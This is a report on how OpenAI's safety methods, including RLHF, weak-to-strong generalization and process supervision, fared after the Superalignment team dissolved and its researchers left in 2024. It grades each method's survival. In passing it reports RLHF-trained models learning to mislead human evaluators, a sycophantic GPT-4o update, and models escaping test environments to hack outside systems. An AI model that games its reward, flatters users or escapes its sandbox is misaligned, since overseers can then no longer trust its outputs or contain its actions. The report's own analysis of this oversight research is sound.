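# What happened to safety methods when their champions left OpenAI in 2024

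## The Superalignment team and how it ended

Superalignment was an OpenAI research team that worked from July 2023 to May 2024 on how people could control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to do what the people responsible for it intend. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Many of the company's other senior alignment researchers also left that year, for the rival lab Anthropic, startups or other work. The methods they had worked on remained in OpenAI's papers and code after the people who knew those methods best had left.

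### Why human feedback was not expected to be enough

The team's research started from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots. RLHF addresses the problem that a language model trained only to predict text does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, the company's large model at the time. People marked which of several outputs was better, and OpenAI used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what a person would prefer. GPT-3 then learned by trial and error to produce text that the reward model scored highly. The human labelers found that the new models, called InstructGPT, gave more appropriate answers and followed explicit constraints more reliably. Jan Leike, who later co-led the Superalignment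 team, co-invented RLHF, as Salib (2024) notes in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*.

RLHF rewards human approval, which is only a proxy for quality. The two mostly coincide on easy tasks but diverge on hard ones, and a model can learn during training to exploit the difference. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this problem among the technique's fundamental limits. The review also cites a 2022 experiment in which people missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even though summarizing is an ordinary task.

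More direct evidence came in September 2024, after the team was gone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. Approval rose after RLHF, but correctness did not necessarily rise with it, and evaluators accepted wrong answers substantially more often. They endorsed more incorrect arguments with complete confidence on a question-answering task, and passed more incorrect programs on a programming task, though mostly at 75 percent confidence. Optimising the model against a better reward made it mislead people far less often, so the fault seems to lie in the imperfect reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself. However, the study could count these mistakes only because somebody knew the right answers, which would not be true for a system whose work nobody can check.

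Two ideas for getting past this limit recur below. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. For instance, one model might flag suspected bugs in another model's code, and a programmer would then decide whether the bugs are real. A chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. People can inspect this text as well as the final answer, either to grade the steps or to look for signs that the model is misbehaving.

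### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI announced the team on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. Leike, then head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, signed the announcement and were to lead the team together. They wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, that nobody had a way to steer it, and that RLHF would not scale because it depends on humans being able to supervise the model. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. In a footnote, they added that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

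The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research, and run it on vast amounts of compute to align its more capable successors, rather than have people align a superintelligence directly. People would only have to vouch for one system about as able as they are, but if they misjudged it, the mistake would carry through every later step. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported hearing little hope for the plan from people who took alignment seriously and understood the proposal, but acknowledged that the sample was biased.

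Leike and Sutskever wrote that to align the first automated researcher, the team would have to develop a scalable training method, validate the resulting model, and stress-test the whole pipeline.

Most of the methods whose later history this report follows belong to the training method, which was meant to supply a training signal on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. One way to get such a signal was scalable oversight. Examples include critic models, which learn to point out errors in another model's output, and verifiers, which learn to check whether a solution is right. The other way was what the founders called generalization, which meant understanding how a model extends the supervision it has received to tasks that people can't supervise. Weak-to-strong generalization comes from this idea. Researchers train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that the stronger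 model will outperform the weaker one. The weak model stands in for future humans trying to supervise models more capable than they are.

Process supervision rewards or grades each step of a model's reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. Process supervision is harder to classify because Leike and Sutskever mentioned neither it nor chains of thought in the announcement. But it functions as a source of training signal, since a person may be able to check the individual steps of an argument that is too long or difficult to judge as a whole.

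In the plan, validation meant automating the search for problematic behaviour and for "problematic internals". Searching the internals requires interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and the team wanted AI systems to do much of that work. Reading a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour also fits under validation, because it aims to find out what a trained model is doing. The team also planned adversarial testing, a stress test of all the other methods together, in which it would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its techniques caught the worst of them.

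Accounts differ on how serious OpenAI's leadership was about the Superalignment team. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* (quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*) that CEO Sam Altman had talked about endowing a prize, but in the spring of 2023 began advocating an in-house team instead. Leike told them that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". He made that remark years later, having left in protest, and it concerns the company's motives more than the quality of the research. Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described the team's work as the most important at the company "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

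### From the board crisis to the resignations

Collin Burns, a researcher on the team, previewed its first paper in a talk titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shortly before the paper came out in December 2023. By then the team had effectively lost one of its two leaders.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors (O'Brien, 2023). Sutskever, a board member, helped prepare the dismissal, voted for it and told Altman the news. In an October 2025 deposition, he confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other, and that he had thought termination appropriate (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology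 officer.

The staff rebelled, and Altman was back within five days. Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and he left the board. He testified at the 2026 trial that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

The testimony gives little sign that the crisis was a fight over alignment research. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour that concerned honesty and resistance to oversight. One section of Sutskever's memo did concern safety procedure, specifically what Altman had told Murati about putting a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, through an internal review board. Sutskever conceded in the deposition that his knowledge of the matter was secondhand. No one in the testimony discusses whether weak supervision can train a strong model, or whether grading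 steps works better than grading answers.

The crisis still damaged the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said Sutskever never came back to work at OpenAI after Altman's return, and from Thanksgiving on had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it. They denied other reports that he was co-leading the team remotely. In their view, the team had lost the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its share of compute. If they are right, Sutskever in practice left in November 2023, not the following May, which matters when comparing the fate of a method with the date of a resignation.

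On Tuesday, May 14, 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. Hetzner (2024) reported the next morning, in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, that Leike had followed within hours with a post that read "I resigned". (Kahn dates Leike's resignation to that Friday, the day Leike explained it in public.) Sutskever's tone was very different from Leike's. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build "both safe and beneficial" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI about as capable as a person across the board. He also praised his successor, Jakub Pachocki.

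By Friday, OpenAI had told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. John Schulman, another co-founder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to a WIRED report cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024).

The resignations may not have caused the team's breakup. In Kahn's account, the leaders resigned and the company then broke up the team. But Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) that OpenAI described the change as a closer integration of the team's work with its other research, and said this had begun "weeks ago". If so, the reorganisation was already under way when Leike and Sutskever quit, so their resignations cannot have caused it. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI began merging the team gradually and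 gave formal notice later.

### Leike's criticism and the company's reply

Leike gave his reasons in a thread on X on May 17. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and that they had now reached a breaking point. Newspapers picked up his line that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which Goldman and Kahn (2024) used in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted more specific parts of the thread. Leike wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and listed security, monitoring, robustness against attack and superalignment among the neglected areas. He wrote that the team had been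 "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

Leike's complaint was about priorities and resources. He did not say that any of the team's methods had failed, or that OpenAI had rejected one on its merits.

Altman first replied that Leike was right and that there was "a lot more to do". On Saturday Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer answer in both their names, preserved in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They wrote that the company had warned about the risks of AGI, done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely, and adopted a Preparedness Framework to systematise its safety work. They expected the future to be harder than the past, and said that a model's release could wait if it did not reach the safety bar. Because there was "no proven playbook", they wanted to be guided by a tight feedback loop, rigorous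 testing and "empirical understanding".

Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical approaches to making future ones safe. That is a fair reading of the post's emphasis, though the post does not draw that contrast. Altman and Brockman listed scalable oversight among the hard problems that still needed solutions, and promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales". They did not mention the four-year goal or the automated alignment researcher. "Theoretical" is also not quite the right word for the team's work. The team's founders had proposed to study the problem empirically on existing models, and its December 2023 paper reported experiments of that kind.

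Outside OpenAI, Salib argued that the departures meant the company had really abandoned its commitment to safety. He reasoned that people who believe advanced AI is dangerous would not otherwise leave, because OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on the problem, with the strongest models to study and immense resources. This argument assumes that researchers had no good alternative. If another lab offered comparable models and was more receptive to their concerns, they could leave OpenAI without giving up on the problem, and could take their methods with them.

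There was also a case for the reorganisation, which Holmes considered in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Axios noted that Google and Meta had already dispersed their own safety and responsibility teams. All three companies argued that such work does more good spread throughout the company than confined to one team. Their critics replied that safety work needs a dedicated team to secure resources and a say in decisions.

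The companies and their critics are making different predictions. If the companies are right, a good method doesn't need its own team, because engineers will adopt it for its usefulness and apply it in training and monitoring the models that OpenAI sells. If the critics are right, a method depends on its champions, the researchers who both developed it and argued inside the lab for the people, compute and use it needed. Leike and Sutskever had been champions in this sense, and both had left OpenAI by the end of May 2024. The question is whether the methods lasted without them.

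## Who left, where they went and who took over the work

Sutskever and Leike were the most prominent safety researchers to leave OpenAI in 2024, but many of their colleagues left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at the company from 2022 until April 2024, estimated that roughly 30 people had been working on the safety of future AGI systems and that only about 16 of them remained in late August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He thought nobody had coordinated the exits, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up" while the company turned towards products.

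These round numbers come from Kokotajlo, a critic who had left OpenAI four months earlier but still had friends doing safety work there. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, but offered no other figure. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. He described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. If he was right, some work may have continued at OpenAI without appearing in papers.

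### The leavers and their next employers

The author lists of two OpenAI papers from 2023 show which of the people who left had worked on these methods. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* introduced the method of that name, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues) compared process supervision with outcome supervision on mathematics problems.

| Researcher | Author of | Departure from OpenAI | Next employer |
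|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Both papers | Resigned, May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Both papers | Resigned, May 2024 | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | *Let's Verify Step by Step* | Resigned, August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines (February 2025) |
| Collin Burns | *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Resigned by August 2024 | Anthropic, then briefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (April 2026) |
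| Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeff Wu | *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Resigned by August 2024 | Goldman names none |
| Yuri Burda | *Let's Verify Step by Step* | Resigned by August 2024 | Goldman names none |
| Steven Bills, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato | Neither | Resigned by August 2024 | Goldman names none |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Neither | Resigned, April 2024 | Goldman names none |

Uesato did not work on OpenAI's process supervision paper, but he was the first author of a 2022 study which found that process and outcome supervision performed about equally well on grade-school mathematics. In the OpenAI paper, Lightman and colleagues compared them using a more capable model, much more human feedback and harder problems, and process supervision performed much better. We can learn little about any training method from Kokotajlo's resignation, because he worked on governance.

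Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a startup whose stated aim is to build a safe superintelligence and nothing else. Leike went to Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). According to Fortune (2025), Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI vice president of research, founded Anthropic after leaving with several colleagues in 2020, partly because they worried that OpenAI was putting commercial success before safety. Leike had a similar complaint when he left.

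On his web page, Leike writes that he co-leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to align an automated alignment researcher. He also lists scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. All of these topics except jailbreak robustness were central to the Superalignment plan, so Leike was evidently able to continue most of that work at Anthropic.

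Schulman joined Anthropic in August 2024 and left in February 2025 for Thinking Machines, a startup that Murati had founded after leaving OpenAI.

Burns also left Anthropic. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked him to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses the national security risks of new AI models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department chose someone else, Chris Fall, while it was still bringing Burns on board. But anonymous sources told The Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were uneasy about his time at Anthropic.

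Leike, Schulman and Burns all went to Anthropic, but two of them had left by the spring of 2026. So if a method did better at Anthropic than at OpenAI, the reason can't simply be that Anthropic kept everyone who brought it there.

### How many authors left

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has twelve authors, five of whom had left OpenAI by late August 2024: Burns, Kirchner, Wu, Leike and Sutskever. *Let's Verify Step by Step* has ten, four of whom had left by then: Burda, Schulman, Leike and Sutskever. Leike, Sutskever and Bowen Baker worked on both papers, so there are nineteen authors in total, at least seven of whom had left.

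These are minimum counts. Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 people had left, and Goldman's article names about a dozen, so it probably omits two or three. The weak-to-strong paper has seven other authors (Baker, Leo Gao, Pavel Izmailov, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet and Manas Joglekar), and Goldman names none of them. The article also does not mention Hunter Lightman or Karl Cobbe, two of the main authors on the process supervision paper. Their absence is weak evidence about where any of them worked at the end of 2024, since the list was incomplete and four months of the year remained.

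Kokotajlo's figures put a rough limit on the losses up to August. If Goldman's article omits three leavers, and all three co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, then eight of the paper's twelve authors would have left and four would have remained at OpenAI. This assumes that Kokotajlo counted all twelve among his 30 safety staff, and he may not have. Still, it seems unlikely that everyone who knew the method first-hand had gone by the end of that summer.

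The two papers also indicate who did most of the work, because an asterisk marks the primary authors.

| | *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | *Let's Verify Step by Step* |
|---|---|---|
| All authors | 12 | 10 |
| Known to have left by August 2024 | 5 | 4 |
| Primary authors | 10 | 4 |
| Primary authors known to have left by August 2024 | 3 | 1 |

The two papers had fourteen primary authors between them, with no overlap, and at least four have left. Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, who were not primary authors of either paper, also left. Going by the available names, OpenAI lost its most senior authors and kept many of those who had run the experiments. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because journalists are more likely to hear about a co-founder's resignation than a junior researcher's.

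### Which of them were champions

Among those who left, Leike was most clearly a champion of safety methods. He writes that he developed OpenAI's approach to alignment research and co-authored the Superalignment team's research roadmap, and he complained publicly about the team's struggle for compute. Sutskever had the most influence. Kahn's sources thought the team lost its political capital when he stopped working in November 2023, so weak-to-strong generalization may have lost its more powerful champion before the paper came out.

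Schulman's case is less clear. He had standing as a co-founder, but being one of ten authors on the process supervision paper doesn't show that he pressed the company to use the method. Burns was the first-listed author of the weak-to-strong paper and presented the work in public, which makes him one of the method's main developers, but authorship doesn't show whether he had any say over budgets.

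The two methods were also organised differently within OpenAI. A footnote in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes the work as a joint project of the "Superalignment Generalization team" and gives a shared team address for correspondence. *Let's Verify Step by Step* lists one person, Cobbe, as its contact. When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, weak-to-strong generalization lost the group responsible for it, while process supervision did not depend on that group in the same way. I expect the reorganisation would have hurt weak-to-strong generalization more even if the same number of people had left each project.

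### Who took over at OpenAI

Schulman was supposed to take over the long-term research, but he left within three months. The rest of the team scattered. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams "where they are permitted to work on similar projects" (Goldman's paraphrase). Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, so this is fairly good evidence that some of the work continued, although he did not name the teams or projects.

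OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee in May 2024 to advise on critical decisions across all its projects. In August, the company added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. Both steps concerned oversight of the company, and neither moved the Superalignment team's research to another team.

AGI Readiness, led by Miles Brundage, is one of two other teams often listed among the safety groups that OpenAI has closed. It was a policy team that advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, and it ended when Brundage left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that part of its work went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go.

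The second team, Mission Alignment, was probably not a direct successor to Superalignment, because its job was different, though Gizmodo suggested in July 2026 that it "seems to have been the successor". According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the team, which was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. TechCrunch, as quoted on Ftrain, also described the team's work as communicating the mission to the public and to employees. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, moved its seven members elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". He resigned that July. The closure may have reduced the influence of safety-minded staff, but it probably had little effect on research into weak supervision or the grading of reasoning steps.

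Safety Systems, the group that handled the safety of OpenAI's current models, was a likelier successor to the Superalignment team. Johannes Heidecke took it over from Lilian Weng in 2024. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, his work covered model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Those subjects are much closer to the Superalignment team's work than anything Mission Alignment did, but they do not show that Heidecke's group adopted any particular method.

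Heidecke left in July 2026, when OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

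Chen's explanation was that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Gizmodo found no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to release products sooner. But the timing was awkward, because the alignment teams were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when OpenAI's models were found to have escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems, according to a WIRED report cited in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The turnover was not limited to safety, as several commercial executives left in the same weeks while the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

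### Preparedness and the hire from Anthropic

The Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, changed leaders even more often. In 2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to a role in AI reasoning, with safety as a related part of the job. A later head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025 to become an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company had by then put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Agarwal left in July 2026.

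In February 2026 OpenAI filled the vacancy with Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, the lab Leike had joined. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. So safety researchers were moving in both directions, and OpenAI could still recruit a senior one two years after the resignations. This counts against Salib's inference that people who took the dangers seriously would no longer want to work there, although one hire can't outweigh the departure of perhaps half the AGI safety staff.

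Scandinaro held the role for about five months. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. Its spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain. In both accounts, senior staff handle the risks by subject, so the dispute is largely about whether that arrangement still amounts to a team. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

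The Next Web gave arguments for and against the new structure. Specialists who sit beside the engineers can influence a system while it is being built, and a central team's warnings are easy to ignore. But no single team now sees all the risks together. The company did slow down a model in August after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, which suggests that the safety process could still affect a release.

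By late September 2026 Jain was OpenAI's safety chief, and told the Wall Street Journal that a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI cancelled the model's planned release, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Jain's standing matters for the safety of released models, but it does not show whether anyone argues for the older research methods, because a company can test a model strictly without using weak-to-strong generalization or process supervision to train it.

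Jakub Pachocki, whose background is in reasoning models, now holds Sutskever's former post of chief scientist, above the safety organisation. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls the first promising results from a project called RLSlow in mid-2023, around the time Sutskever and Leike announced their team. The results convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. He also calls in the essay for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He thus shares much of Sutskever's concern about superintelligence, but came to it through the reasoning research that produced OpenAI's later models.

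## How to tell whether a method survived

Judging whether a method survived at OpenAI takes evidence about the method itself as well as the people who worked on it, because a lab can keep using a method after its inventors leave or drop it while they still work there. It also requires deciding what counts as the same method, since researchers rarely leave a technique unchanged for long.

### What to follow

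A lab can keep or lose each of five things separately: a method's exact procedure, its underlying idea, its name, the people who developed it, and the resources the lab gives it, such as staff, data and compute. The exact procedure is the one in the original paper, including the algorithm and the kind of data. The underlying idea is the smaller set of steps without which it would be a different method. A lab might keep the idea under a new name, or keep the name for something that works quite differently.

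The survival grades below apply to a method's underlying idea. Requiring the exact procedure would be too strict, because researchers change details in almost every paper, and matching only the name would be too loose. People and resources affect a method's prospects, but they don't show that it survived, because a well-staffed team can work on a method for years without the lab ever using it. Writing down the method's defining steps before looking at the evidence makes it harder to stretch the definition to fit something the lab is doing.

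### Five levels of survival

| Level | Meaning | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No trace | A search of the lab's papers, code and system cards turns up nothing |
| 1 | Cited | The lab's researchers list the original paper in their references but do not build on it |
| 2 | Under active research | The lab's researchers publish new papers or code that test or develop the method |
| 3 | Tried on production models | The lab reports experiments on a model that its customers use, or on a version of one |
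| 4 | In routine use | A system card or company statement confirms that the lab trains or monitors its models with the method |

A system card is a lab's description of a new model's training, tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains a clear example of level 4 evidence, about a method called safe-completions. This method trains a model to be as helpful as the safety policy allows, instead of either complying fully or refusing. OpenAI wrote, "We incorporated this approach into GPT-5 models", and reported that these models were safer and more helpful than an earlier model trained to refuse. The comparison alone would have been evidence for level 3.

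The verb used to describe a method often shows whether it is at level 2 or level 4. Pachocki describes chain-of-thought monitoring as a tool OpenAI already relies on to study its models, which is level 4. He also hopes to train monitors with direct access to a network's internals, and writes that the company is "actively pursuing" such ideas, which is level 2.

Each grade needs a date and a lab. Anthropic's use of a method does not raise OpenAI's grade, and a remark about the whole industry raises neither lab's grade. Each grade is a minimum, because labs disclose little about how they train their models. Level 0 is therefore the hardest to establish, and "no public trace" is usually the safer wording. A company's statements are better evidence that it uses a method than that the method works. The company has an interest in how it describes its own safety work, but almost no one else knows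 which methods it uses.

### Where the evidence misleads

The most common mistake is probably to treat a published paper as evidence that a method is in use. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog, presents a method called ARGO. ARGO trains a model to write a rubric, a list of grading criteria, that leads an AI judge to prefer the same answers as a given reward model. People can then read the rubric to find out what the reward model favours. The paper does not establish that OpenAI now audits its reward models this way, and the researchers still did not know whether editing a rubric and training on the edited version would change a model's behaviour as intended. ARGO therefore belongs at level 2 unless OpenAI reports using it on production models.

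Comparing the steps of two methods can reveal differences that a shared name hides. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired people to compare pairs of summaries, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that OpenAI trained an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. Both methods use human feedback, but the labelers were trained and chose between two summaries, while the users rated a single answer.

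A lab's silence about a method is weak evidence that the lab has abandoned it. The training section of OpenAI's GPT-5 card, from August 2025, mentioned reinforcement learning but not RLHF. Seven months later, Sodhi and colleagues described reward models trained on human preferences as a current influence on the company's models. The card's training section is only a few paragraphs long, and an omission would be stronger evidence in a document meant to list every training method. A lack of published research is even harder to interpret if, as Kokotajlo believed, OpenAI discouraged some of its staff from publishing.

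The last mistake is to take a new method for an old one that it resembles. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The signal favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited. The episode shows that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, but not that it uses RLHF in particular, although RLHF has similar trouble with imperfect rewards. OpenAI did not explain whether human judgments had shaped the reward, and an AI grader with a written description of the personality could have produced it just as well.

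### A worked example: RLHF

RLHF is a good test case for the procedure because its early developers left OpenAI in several waves, and the company's documents cover the years before and after each wave. Its three defining steps are collecting human comparisons of outputs, training a reward model on those comparisons, and using reinforcement learning against that reward model.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, connected the first two steps with a formula. The reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

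P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

When two options have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 percent chance that a person will choose each one. A two-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues credited earlier researchers with this basic approach and described their own contribution as making it work with modern deep learning on much more complex behaviour.

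OpenAI's researchers then changed the procedure repeatedly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) moved it from games and robots to text. Stiennon and colleagues reorganised how people gave feedback, and the InstructGPT project extended the procedure to a wide range of customer requests.

| Version | What people judged | Amount of feedback |
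|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Video clips, one to two seconds long, of Atari games and simulated robots | Several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Continuations of a text, and summaries | 5,000 comparisons for style, 60,000 for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | Answers to prompts, mostly from customers | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |

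The algorithms changed too. The 2017 team used different reinforcement learning algorithms for games and for robots, while the 2020 and 2022 teams used one called PPO. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model drifted too far from its starting point. If a method survived only when its exact procedure stayed the same, RLHF would have been replaced several times while Paul Christiano, one of its main inventors, was still working on it. But the formula and the three steps stayed the same from the video clips to the Reddit summaries.

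Christiano led the team behind the 2020 paper. Amodei, who co-authored the first three papers, left that December (OpenAI, 2020). Commenters in a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, also listed Tom Brown and Amanda Askell as leaving. Each had worked on at least one of the four papers. Christiano left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He told TIME that he mainly wanted to return to theoretical research, but that he also had less reason to work with people at OpenAI because his collaborators had left for Anthropic.

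Both OpenAI researchers who co-wrote the 2017 paper had left by the time the company published the InstructGPT results. But Leike, who had worked on that paper at DeepMind, had joined OpenAI to lead its alignment team, and he and Ryan Lowe led the InstructGPT project. Leike, Schulman and Jeff Wu left in 2024, and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* identifies Lowe as a former employee by the spring of 2025. Christiano, Askell and Sandhini Agarwal also left, so at least seven of the 20 InstructGPT authors had gone by July 2026, including both project leads.

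**Use after the departures.** In February 2025, nine months after Leike resigned, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4.5 system card* that it had trained the model with new techniques and "traditional methods" including RLHF, similar to those it had used for GPT-4o. This is level 4 evidence. OpenAI named the method but did not describe the steps.

The company's account of the GPT-4o update that May gives more detail about the procedure. OpenAI still began with example answers written by people or existing models, then used reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT team had relied mainly on one reward model trained on labelers' rankings, but the reward now combined many signals, including whether an answer was correct, safe and in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour. The idea had survived, but probably as one part of a larger system.

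The best late evidence comes from the March 2026 post that introduced ARGO. Sodhi and colleagues wrote that reward models, trained on "millions of human preference judgments", "quietly shape what our models learn to do". They compared these reward models to the ones in the InstructGPT paper, distinguished them from AI judges that follow a rubric, and described optimising models against the reward. The post covers all three defining steps of RLHF, so the method was at level 4 at OpenAI in March 2026. The reference to millions of judgments suggests that OpenAI was collecting far more feedback than in 2022, but it doesn't show how many staff or how much compute the method received.

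The evidence from September 2026 that RLHF survived is weaker than it looks. Pachocki wrote that RLHF "was key to training early AI assistants", which describes the past. He wrote that an evaluator, "usually" an AI, now checks whether a model's actions fit a preference model, a specification or a constitution. A preference model may well have learned from human choices, but he did not say whether it had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention human feedback in its training section either.

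OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.6 listed information from "human trainers" among the model's training data, but the equivalent passage for Astra omits the phrase. The omission doesn't mean that people stopped contributing. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports that OpenAI used data that it and its vendors had created, some of it with experienced professionals. The form has no question about preference labels, so we can't tell from it whether that data included any. OpenAI probably still used RLHF for Astra, since nothing suggests that it dropped the method in the six months after Sodhi's post, but the confirmed grade dates from March.

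Amodei, Askell and Leike all went to Anthropic, but OpenAI's documents are not a basis for grading Anthropic. The newsletter Interconnects called RLHF and related methods "absolutely central to current models" in 2025, but that statement is about models in general and can't replace Anthropic's own system cards. Levels 3 and 4 would make little sense for Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which did theoretical research and tested other companies' models but had no production models of its own.

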